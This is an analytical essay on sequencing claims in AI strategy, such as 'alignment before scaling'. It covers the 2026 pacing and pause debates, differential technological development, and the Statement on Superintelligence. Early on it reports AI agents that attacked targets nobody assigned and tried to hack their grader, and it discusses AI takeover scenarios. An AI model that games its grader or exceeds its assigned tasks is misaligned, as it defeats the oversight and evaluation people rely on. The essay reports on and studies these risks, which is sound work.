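# Sequencing arguments in AI strategy: when "X must come before Y" holds

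## The dispute over what must come before more powerful AI

Many positions in AI strategy are claims that X, the precondition, must come before Y, the gated activity, starts or goes further. These are called sequencing claims. For example, some people hold that a treaty, a reliable test or a way to inspect a model's inner workings must be in place before developers build more powerful AI. Philosophers and safety researchers have argued over such claims for more than two decades, and the heads of the largest AI companies joined the argument publicly in the autumn of 2026.

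The sharpest exchange began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on AI companies to improve their models more gradually so that the work of preventing harm can catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given moment, and frontier companies are the few firms that build them. Two developments convinced him. The first was that AI began to advance much faster in about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, attacked targets that nobody had told them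 to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that someone independent can check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that these steps don't have to happen strictly in order. He also distinguishes pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of development, from a pause, which means stopping for a fixed time or until some condition holds. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a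 pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely.

Others do want a pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He wants nobody to develop AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to make it safe, which is a nearly pure sequencing claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher,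 thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause, until alignment and security are much better.

Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, far more than the American lead over China, so he treats the international deal as central. He also doubts that Amodei's measures would provide even the extra year or two. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, from modelling he describes as highly uncertain, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the field closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts,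 without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small.

The most pessimistic camp rejects that premise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The institute expects human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to favor speed, and the remaining question is whether the world can wait.

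Several powerful people oppose any coordinated delay. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) collects their statements. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, said that every company already has the incentive, and faces enough legal liability, to make its own models safe. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces suffice and that innovation and safety can advance together. Two days after the executives' appeal, President Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Zuckerberg's position is closer to Amodei's than it looks, because a company that moves only "at the pace required to train its models safely" is also holding capability back until its safety work is ready. He differs in refusing to do this jointly with competitors.

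Sam Altman of OpenAI holds a view closer to Amodei's. He accepts that safety measures have significant costs and that progress should be rapid but slower than it could be. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he had also called for an agreement between the US and China.

### The employees' letter

Six weeks before his essay, Amodei had signed a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was released on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and several of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

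The signers start from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, so society may need a way to gain time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier development at once. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such technical and political tools.

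The letter's signers want option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and do not ask anyone to slow down now. Their request still contains a sequencing claim, since the mechanisms for slowing down have to exist before anyone needs to use them. Signers differ over how much further to go. In the personal comments under the letter, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government is involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the world to coordinate on slowing the race itself.

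### What would wait, and for what

Most of these people would slow or stop scaling, which means making AI models more capable, chiefly with more computing power, more data and better training methods. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, which adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model does well on its training tasks. Nobody can read the resulting settings the way a programmer reads code, and a model can score well in training but still act in ways its makers did not want.

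Each of several kinds of work has supporters who would make it a precondition for more powerful AI. Huamani defines alignment as making sure that models' actions match human values and intentions. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it arrives at what it does, hoping to spot a dangerous tendency before it shows in behaviour. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems, and what it tends to do when it has the chance. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and company rules for building and using models.

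Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Safety progress is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. None of them can replace the others. Excellent tests do little for a company if it has to release a model that fails them. A government with full power to halt training still needs some way to tell when to use that power.

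### Where the concern with order comes from

The idea that the order of inventions matters is older than any of the companies now arguing over it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He was pessimistic about bans because, in a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But people can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which of them arrives first. He therefore proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many powers had the means of attack.

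If a dangerous technology arrives in year D and an adequate defence arrives later, in year P, the world is vulnerable for P − D years. Delaying the danger by three years shortens that period as much as bringing the defence forward by three years. So the principle does not require anyone to stop anything, provided that the defence arrives first.

When Bostrom applied his argument to AI, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with the dangers of other technologies. For example, it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the gap between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen disputes that step in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He points out that if superintelligence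 helps attackers more than defenders, it makes matters worse. In the terms above, it would then bring D forward by more years than P.

Nielsen now finds it plausible that the world may need superintelligence to develop protective technologies. In his November essay, Amodei similarly expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built or misused AI.

Later authors tried to make the principle usable. Bostrom restated it in 2019 with more weight on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues recast it in *Differential Technology Development* as a principle for research funders and regulators. They divided protective technologies into those that make the risky technology itself safer, those that defend against its harms, and those that replace it with a less risky way of doing the same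 job, as low-emission energy replaces coal. They also noted that the principle can be applied only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can influence when it arrives.

Nielsen doubts that people can often meet the first condition. He accepts that flame-retardant building materials reduce risk, but the effect of a missile shield is less clear. It protects the country that owns it, but many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme feared that it would also make that country readier to strike first, because it would have less reason to fear retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same technology obviously offensive, and he concludes that independent judges need to revisit each classification regularly. AI safety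 research has this problem too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and can bring in money for the scaling that it was meant to precede.

Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it will not stop someone determined. In Nielsen's view, public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them very expensive to develop, without an outright ban. Bostrom's premise also applied chiefly to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants, whereas frontier AI runs on chips that only a few very large plants can make. Nielsen's example of a technology that has proved hard to copy is the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines,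 which the United States has used since 2018 to restrict sales to China. The argument for steering the order of technologies because nobody can stop them is therefore weaker for AI than for the nanomachines Bostrom had in mind.

### Chronology

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
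- **September 2023:** Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy, a company rule that ties further scaling to safeguards.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- **28 July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI.
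- **12 September 2026:** Amodei published his first pacing essay.
- **22 November 2026:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, in a post quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei published his second essay, with five principles for legislation.

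Amodei writes that the first of these proposals, a pause, made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them for signs of danger to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks present models are extremely useful for the same research. If he is right, the demand to slow down and do the safety work was premature in 2023 but sound in 2026, and a slogan such as "alignment before scaling" is too general to distinguish the two cases.

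Any such claim therefore raises three questions. The first is what it means, including which precondition must be met, how completely, and before how much of which activity. The second is what would justify it, given that waiting has drawbacks and rivals may not wait. The third is when it would be better to advance safety and capability together, perhaps with capability held to a slower pace, than to finish one before continuing the other.

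## What "X must come before Y" can mean

A slogan such as "alignment before scaling" names a precondition and a gated activity, but it gives nobody a way to tell whether a developer has complied. Compare the ordinary rule that a restaurant may not open until an inspector has approved its kitchen. A complete sequencing claim settles the same five things as that rule:

- What X is, and how much of it is enough. The kitchen has to meet a published hygiene standard, but it doesn't have to be free of every germ.
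- What Y is, and at what level it stops. The owner may build the kitchen and cook trial meals but may not serve the public.
- Whom the rule binds. It applies to every restaurant in the city.
- Who judges whether X is in place. An inspector does, and the owner doesn't get to choose which one.
- What follows if X never arrives. The restaurant stays shut, though the owner can make repairs and apply again.

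Two people can endorse "alignment before scaling" while one wants to stop all large training runs this year and the other wants one more round of tests before each release. They may not notice that they disagree until someone spells out what the phrase requires.

### Four senses of "must"

People also use the word "must" for four different reasons to wait, and each reason needs its own kind of evidence.

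Sometimes "X must come before Y" means that Y is impossible without X. *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI*, an essay about why safety research might finish too late, raises a possible example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and FAI, or "friendly AI", is the essay's term for a superintelligent system that does a good job of helping people.) Researchers may be unable to work out how to assemble a safe general AI until they have discovered the components of general AI. In that case, they would have to learn how to build general AI before they could learn how to build it safely. No law is needed to enforce this order, because nobody can break it, but it limits which orders a law can sensibly require.

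More often, Y is possible without X but unacceptably dangerous, like skydiving without checking the parachute. Most calls to solve alignment before building superintelligence have this form. They depend on how large the danger is, so two people who agree on every definition can still disagree about whether to wait. The speakers in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted, gave very different estimates of the danger. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% if companies remain free to launch superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%.

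In other cases X becomes much harder once Y has happened. Electricians, for example, run cables through a wall before the plasterer closes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, applies this argument to verifying that countries keep a treaty. Inspectors could monitor frontier AI development today because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The longer governments wait, the more likely these chips are to spread and the supply bottlenecks to ease. On this argument, the treaty (X) should come before the spread of chips (Y) because a later treaty would be harder to verify, even if the spread itself harms nobody. This may be a better argument for hurrying the treaty than for stopping the chips.

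Finally, Y may have to wait because X will show whether Y should be done at all. A house buyer gets a survey before signing the contract. Similarly, before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it would help terrorists make biological weapons. The survey does not make the house sounder, so it is worth waiting for only if some possible finding would stop the purchase. Likewise, a company gains nothing by running the tests first if it would release its model whatever they found.

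Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't refute the others. For instance, developers have trained very capable models whose inner workings they can't read. This refutes the claim that interpretability is needed to make AI work, but it has little bearing on whether going without interpretability is too dangerous.

### Order, gradualness and delay

Someone who wants superintelligence to arrive in 2050 rather than 2030 may want order, gradualness, or the delay itself. Order means that a particular protective development comes first. Gradualness means that the technology arrives in many small steps rather than a few large ones. Delay gives people more time for every kind of protective work, including work nobody has thought of yet.

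"X must come before Y" is a claim about order, so the dates of X and Y matter to it only because they determine which comes first. Suppose governments want every company that makes DNA to screen its orders for dangerous pathogens before AI models can design new ones. If the models are due in 2028 and the screening in 2029, delaying the models by two years means the screening comes first. But if the same delay also holds up the screening until 2031, the models still come first. Speeding up the screening instead would probably meet less opposition.

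Gradual progress helps in a different way, by giving people a chance to see minor failures before major ones and to do more of the protective work while they understand the technology fairly well. When Amodei asks for pacing, he is partly asking for gradual progress. But progress can be gradual without any particular safeguard ever being ready.

The AI Futures Project has proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Everyone can tell when that date has arrived, but it will arrive whether or not the safety work is done. Delay can also make progress less gradual. If chips and research ideas pile up during a long halt in training, developers may make a sudden jump when the halt ends, a problem known as overhang.

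### Thresholds, ratios and ladders

Rules about order come in two main forms. A threshold rule keeps Y at or below a fixed level, y*, until X is complete. With X and Y as measures of the two things at a given time, and x* as the level at which X is complete, this means Y ≤ y* while X < x*. A ratio rule lets both advance but limits Y's growth in proportion to X's. It requires ΔY ≤ k·ΔX over each period, where Δ means the change during the period and k is the most Y may grow per unit of growth in X.

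Amodei makes a ratio claim when he proposes pacing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular online video creators, makes one too. Its signers complain that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it. They want international agreements to slow AI down and name no level at which it should stop.

The difficulty with a ratio rule is choosing k. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures that such a rule might use: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Oversight is closest to X, and automated research is closest to Y. But someone would still have to decide how much oversight must improve before AI may do another tenth of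 the research. A ratio also preserves any initial gap, so if safety is already dangerously far behind, letting the two grow at equal rates keeps it just as far behind.

A threshold avoids the exchange rate that a ratio needs, but it requires no X until Y nears the limit, and then all of it at once. The common limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November fall between a threshold and a ratio. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as each company committing to a series of limits, each tied to its own safety milestone. A single limit would make this a threshold rule, while many closely spaced limits would make it work much like a ratio.

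Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models' abilities kept growing. Whoever writes a rule has to choose a measure of Y that tracks the danger closely enough, which is as hard as saying what counts as X.

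### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known sequencing claim about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will" be done safely and under control, and until the project had "strong" public support.

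In the original wording, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, which makes them necessary but not sufficient. A government could accept that both had been met and keep the prohibition for some other reason. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorsed in March, includes a later, similar clause. As *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces it, superintelligence should be prohibited "until" the conditions hold, which most readers would take to mean that the prohibition then ends. Scientists also need to agree only that development "can" be done safely, which is easier to satisfy than "will" because a safe method may exist that some developers would not use.

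The drafters may not have intended these differences. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also summarises the original with "until". But a company that had spent billions meeting the conditions would care a great deal about which version was law.

Y is less definite than it looks. The introduction to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release uses "most". Ball's main objection concerns the definition. He imagines a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics and is better than anyone at writing code and reasoning about law. He thinks such a system could be very beneficial without threatening to take over, and he fears that any statutory definition would ban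 it. The system might escape a ban that used "essentially all" but could well be caught by one that used "most".

Supporters also disagree about Y, and the same sentence can support either a rule that might stop nothing for years or one that would forbid repeating training runs already done. Mowshowitz, who signed, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the prohibition should cover only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. He notes that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the prohibition would barely affect development during that time. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer their draft treaty as an example of how the same prohibition could work in practice. It would ban any training run above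 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. They set the limit so low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods keep raising what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing.

Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. People could rightly say that child labour should be banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", he argues, and broad agreement then gave experts a reason to work out the details. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. In the debate Tegmark went on to sketch a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. His version and the draft treaty complete the claim in very different ways:

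| | The Statement | Tegmark's regulator | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, and how much of it | Scientific consensus and public support, with no measure of either | Quantified evidence that the harms are acceptably small | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment |
| Y, and where it stops | Development of superintelligence | Launch of any system that credible experts think could cause harm | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads toward superintelligence |
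| Whom it binds | Not stated | AI companies | All countries, through a coalition led by the US and China |
| Who judges | Not stated | Independent experts with no financial stake | An executive council, at first the US and China, governs the treaty |
| If X never arrives | Not stated | The company may not launch, but may try again | The halt continues, potentially for decades |

Tegmark's scheme avoids defining superintelligence, because the law would list unacceptable harms and companies would have to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball replied that this is a licensing system and no longer a ban, and he has a point. Tegmark mostly describes a check before launch, whereas the Statement prohibits development, and a system that escapes during training does its damage before any launch. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, closed that gap in September 2026 by calling on every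 country to require licences before both development and release, and to halt all work on recursive self-improvement. In his *Statement*, Aguirre also asks for criminal liability for executives.

Ball's objection to the judge seems to me the stronger one, though it applies to licensing more than to the Statement itself.

He would not worry much about the outcome if a panel such as the Supreme Court voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, but he does worry that a panel of unions and other interested parties could block a useful model because it would replace jobs. Tegmark agreed that signers had many motives. The retired admiral Mike Mullen feared loss of control as a threat to national security, the commentator Steve Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned for human dignity. Proof that a system was controllable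 would resolve Mullen's worry but not Bannon's or the religious leaders'.

The condition of public support leaves room for those other motives, and a poll gives some idea of how hard that condition would be to meet. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before the Statement. The institute reported that 64% did not want superhuman AI until it is safe, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 34% who would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe, and 30% who would never allow it.

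A further 16% were already in favour and 16% were ambivalent. If convincing evidence of safety persuaded everyone except those who answered "never" or weren't sure, support would reach 66%. That would be enough if "strong" means a clear majority, but not if it means three-quarters. Respondents' preferred judges were international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators.

### When "not yet" amounts to "never"

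If nobody can ever certify X, a rule that Y must wait for X is in effect a permanent ban. Some signers seem to read the Statement this way. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, so for him the first condition can never hold. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called the text an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, also a leading AI researcher, described the science that would let people advance to superintelligence safely.

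A permanent ban is a defect when the rule's proposers would accept Y on some attainable evidence but their wording rules it out. "Until proven safe" often has this fault. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and says that people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. Ball notes that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark gives nuclear reactors as an example of a better standard, one that a builder can either meet or fail. The builder must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

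The problem may also lie outside the wording. Researchers may have to build part of the forbidden system to get the evidence, as Ball thinks they would. Or the condition may depend on people whom the rule gives no reason to act. California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants, for example, lasts until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste.

In other cases the rule is meant to ban Y permanently if X never happens. If a company cannot show that its reactor is safe enough, the regulator refuses permission, however hard the company tried or however difficult the calculation was. Tegmark wants the same burden of proof for superintelligence. He accepts that societies learned to make cars safe through accidents, but thinks this method fails for technologies where even one mistake would be unacceptable. On that view, if nobody ever finds a way to control superintelligence, nobody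 should ever build it. This position is coherent, but it needs stronger premises than a temporary halt does, because people would lose the benefits permanently.

Asking supporters what evidence would persuade them to let Y go ahead usually shows whether they mean "not yet" or "never". In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a complete shutdown of frontier training. Even he wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, with precision, preparation and new scientific insights. His claim is a "not yet" with a very demanding X, and it gives people a reason to fund research that might satisfy X. Supporters who can't name any such evidence are defending a prohibition and should argue for it directly. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had read "we shouldn't do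 this ever", since his concern was how research could proceed under "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who used to work at OpenAI, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

Supporters of continued development face the reverse question of what would make them stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To hold the company to that, outsiders would need to know what evidence would change its mind and who would judge that evidence.

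## When waiting for a precondition is worth its cost

Even a sequencing claim that settles what X and Y are, whom the rule binds and who judges can still be wrong. The general argument for strict order, in which Y does not start or does not pass a stated level until X is complete, needs seven premises:

1. Doing Y without X risks grave harm.
2. Nobody could undo the harm.
3. Having X first would greatly reduce the risk.
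4. People can reach X without doing Y.
5. People can recognise when X has arrived.
6. Waiting costs less than it saves.
7. Everyone whose conduct matters will keep to the order.

If any of these assumptions is false, the argument for a strict order fails, though a weaker rule may still be justified. For instance, if rivals ignore the rule, whoever obeys it may fall behind without making anyone safer.

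Economists and philosophers have worked out in some detail when the second, third and sixth premises hold, often by studying decisions unrelated to AI.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people should be slower to make decisions they can't reverse, such as clearing an ancient forest. A city has little reason to wait for a perfect study before placing a bus stop, because it can move the stop later.

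OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the reasoning with a forest that its owner could convert to farmland. The farmland would yield 50 units in each of two periods. The forest would yield 10 in the first period. In the second, it would be equally likely to yield 150, if its plants turn out to contain valuable medicines, or 10, if they don't. Clearing the forest now would yield 100 in total, while promising to keep it forever would yield 90 on average. If those were the only choices, the owner should clear it.

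The owner can also leave the forest standing for one period, find out whether the medicines exist, and then decide. That yields 10 units at first, then 150 if the medicines exist or 50 from farming if they don't, for an average total of 110. The option value of waiting is the 10 units by which this exceeds the better of the two immediate commitments.

The calculation in this example uses plain averages and gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on the owner being timid. Waiting is better because the future is uncertain, clearing is irreversible, and the owner will learn something in time to use it. The OECD handbook notes that delay gains nothing if the owner won't learn anything in time.

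Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. AI developers mostly choose how far to go, which is more like choosing how much of the forest to clear. Several later economists thought the result often failed for such choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it holds widely for these choices too, and that the true exceptions are rather special cases.

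Option value may still be small. The OECD handbook describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Option value can tip a close decision, but making that decision still requires estimating what is at stake.

Waiting is also irreversible, which is a harder problem for the second premise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A patient who dies while a drug awaits approval gains nothing when the approval comes. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but the warming that follows from not spending it is hard to reverse. So even if an AI catastrophe would be irreversible,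 that alone does not show that waiting is the cautious choice.

The best reply is that irreversibility comes in degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking how far the effects would fade by themselves, and how far people could reverse them. Human extinction is at one extreme, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Delaying a technology is usually nearer the other, because most of its benefits still arrive, only later, although some people die before they do. Many harms fall in between. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. The second premise is therefore strong when Y could lead to people permanently losing control of AI, and much weaker for most everyday uses of AI.

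### Whether X would reduce the risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates with the time spent in a situation, from step risk, which comes from making a transition. Villagers who live below an active volcano and can leave only by a weak rope bridge would face both. Each year they stay adds to the chance that an eruption kills them, which is a state risk. Crossing the bridge is a step risk, which they face once whether they cross this year or in ten years.

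Slowing AI down reduces the step risk of building superintelligence, meaning the risk from the transition itself, only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer. Delay also prolongs the world's exposure to pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of existing AI systems, some of which superintelligence might prevent.

Crossing the bridge slowly is safer for the villagers only if they use the time to test each plank. The benefit of gradual AI development likewise depends on whether people look for faults at each stage and fix what they find.

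Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a simple model by D. Binder of how long the villagers should spend on repairs. In this model, they should keep working as long as their chance of a safe crossing grows proportionally faster than the danger from the volcano accumulates. If a year of repairs would raise that chance from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an eruption is below about 2.5%.

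The third premise also assumes that people know what to repair. The British technology scholar David Collingridge doubted that they usually do. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that a new technology is easiest to control early, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, when there were few cars, a government could easily have planned its suburbs around railways, but it had no experience of traffic jams or smog. By the time it did, millions of people had bought houses that they could reach only by car, and the suburbs were no longer easy to change.

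*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people discover a technology's effects by deploying it, expanding it and building it into their economic and social lives, and that these same steps make it hard to change.

Collingridge's dilemma gives people who insist on X before Y a reason to act before Y spreads, but also a reason to doubt that they have chosen the right X. A rule written in 2015 might have required safeguards for game-playing programs and overlooked language models. Amodei made this kind of complaint about the pause proposed in 2023, arguing that nobody could have said what to do with the extra time.

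One option is to let X change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators treat early rules as provisional and update them as they learn. A law could fix who decides whether a model is safe enough while leaving the tests open to revision. Another option is to choose an X that would be useful against many different dangers. One example is the ability to halt frontier training, which the employees' letter asked governments to develop. People can want that ability without predicting exactly what will go wrong.

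### Learning before use and learning through use

Society could also adopt a technology slowly while learning how dangerous it is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of this choice, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

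Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half the sectors cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output.

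Under these assumptions, society should let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and speed up adoption as it grows more confident. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if a disaster would do more damage in a sector than the technology produces there. This is because its power to do damage also grows faster, and because its future benefits are so large that a short delay loses little of their total value, while a disaster could lose a great deal. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, the faster-improving technology should spread sooner.

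In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Zuckerberg's argument that companies already have the incentive to make their models safe would therefore hold only if each company bore all the harm its models caused. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, while letting the other sectors adopt it without waiting.

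These results support slow adoption, but they don't support a pause in scaling. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so development continues while society delays using it. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger just as fast when hardly anyone has adopted the technology.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans changes that last assumption and gets nearly the opposite result. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster, so that people can discover the harms and respond. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement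 of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans suggests running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing development.

Gans is probably right about those harms. Nobody could have learned how chatbots affect homework without any students using them. But his argument assumes that society survives the harms it learns from, and people might not find out that an AI takeover was possible until one happened. Years without a disaster are also less reassuring than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where the danger is present from the start. If AI systems can take over only once they pass a certain level of ability, a decade without a takeover by weaker systems shows little about stronger ones.

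### A worked example

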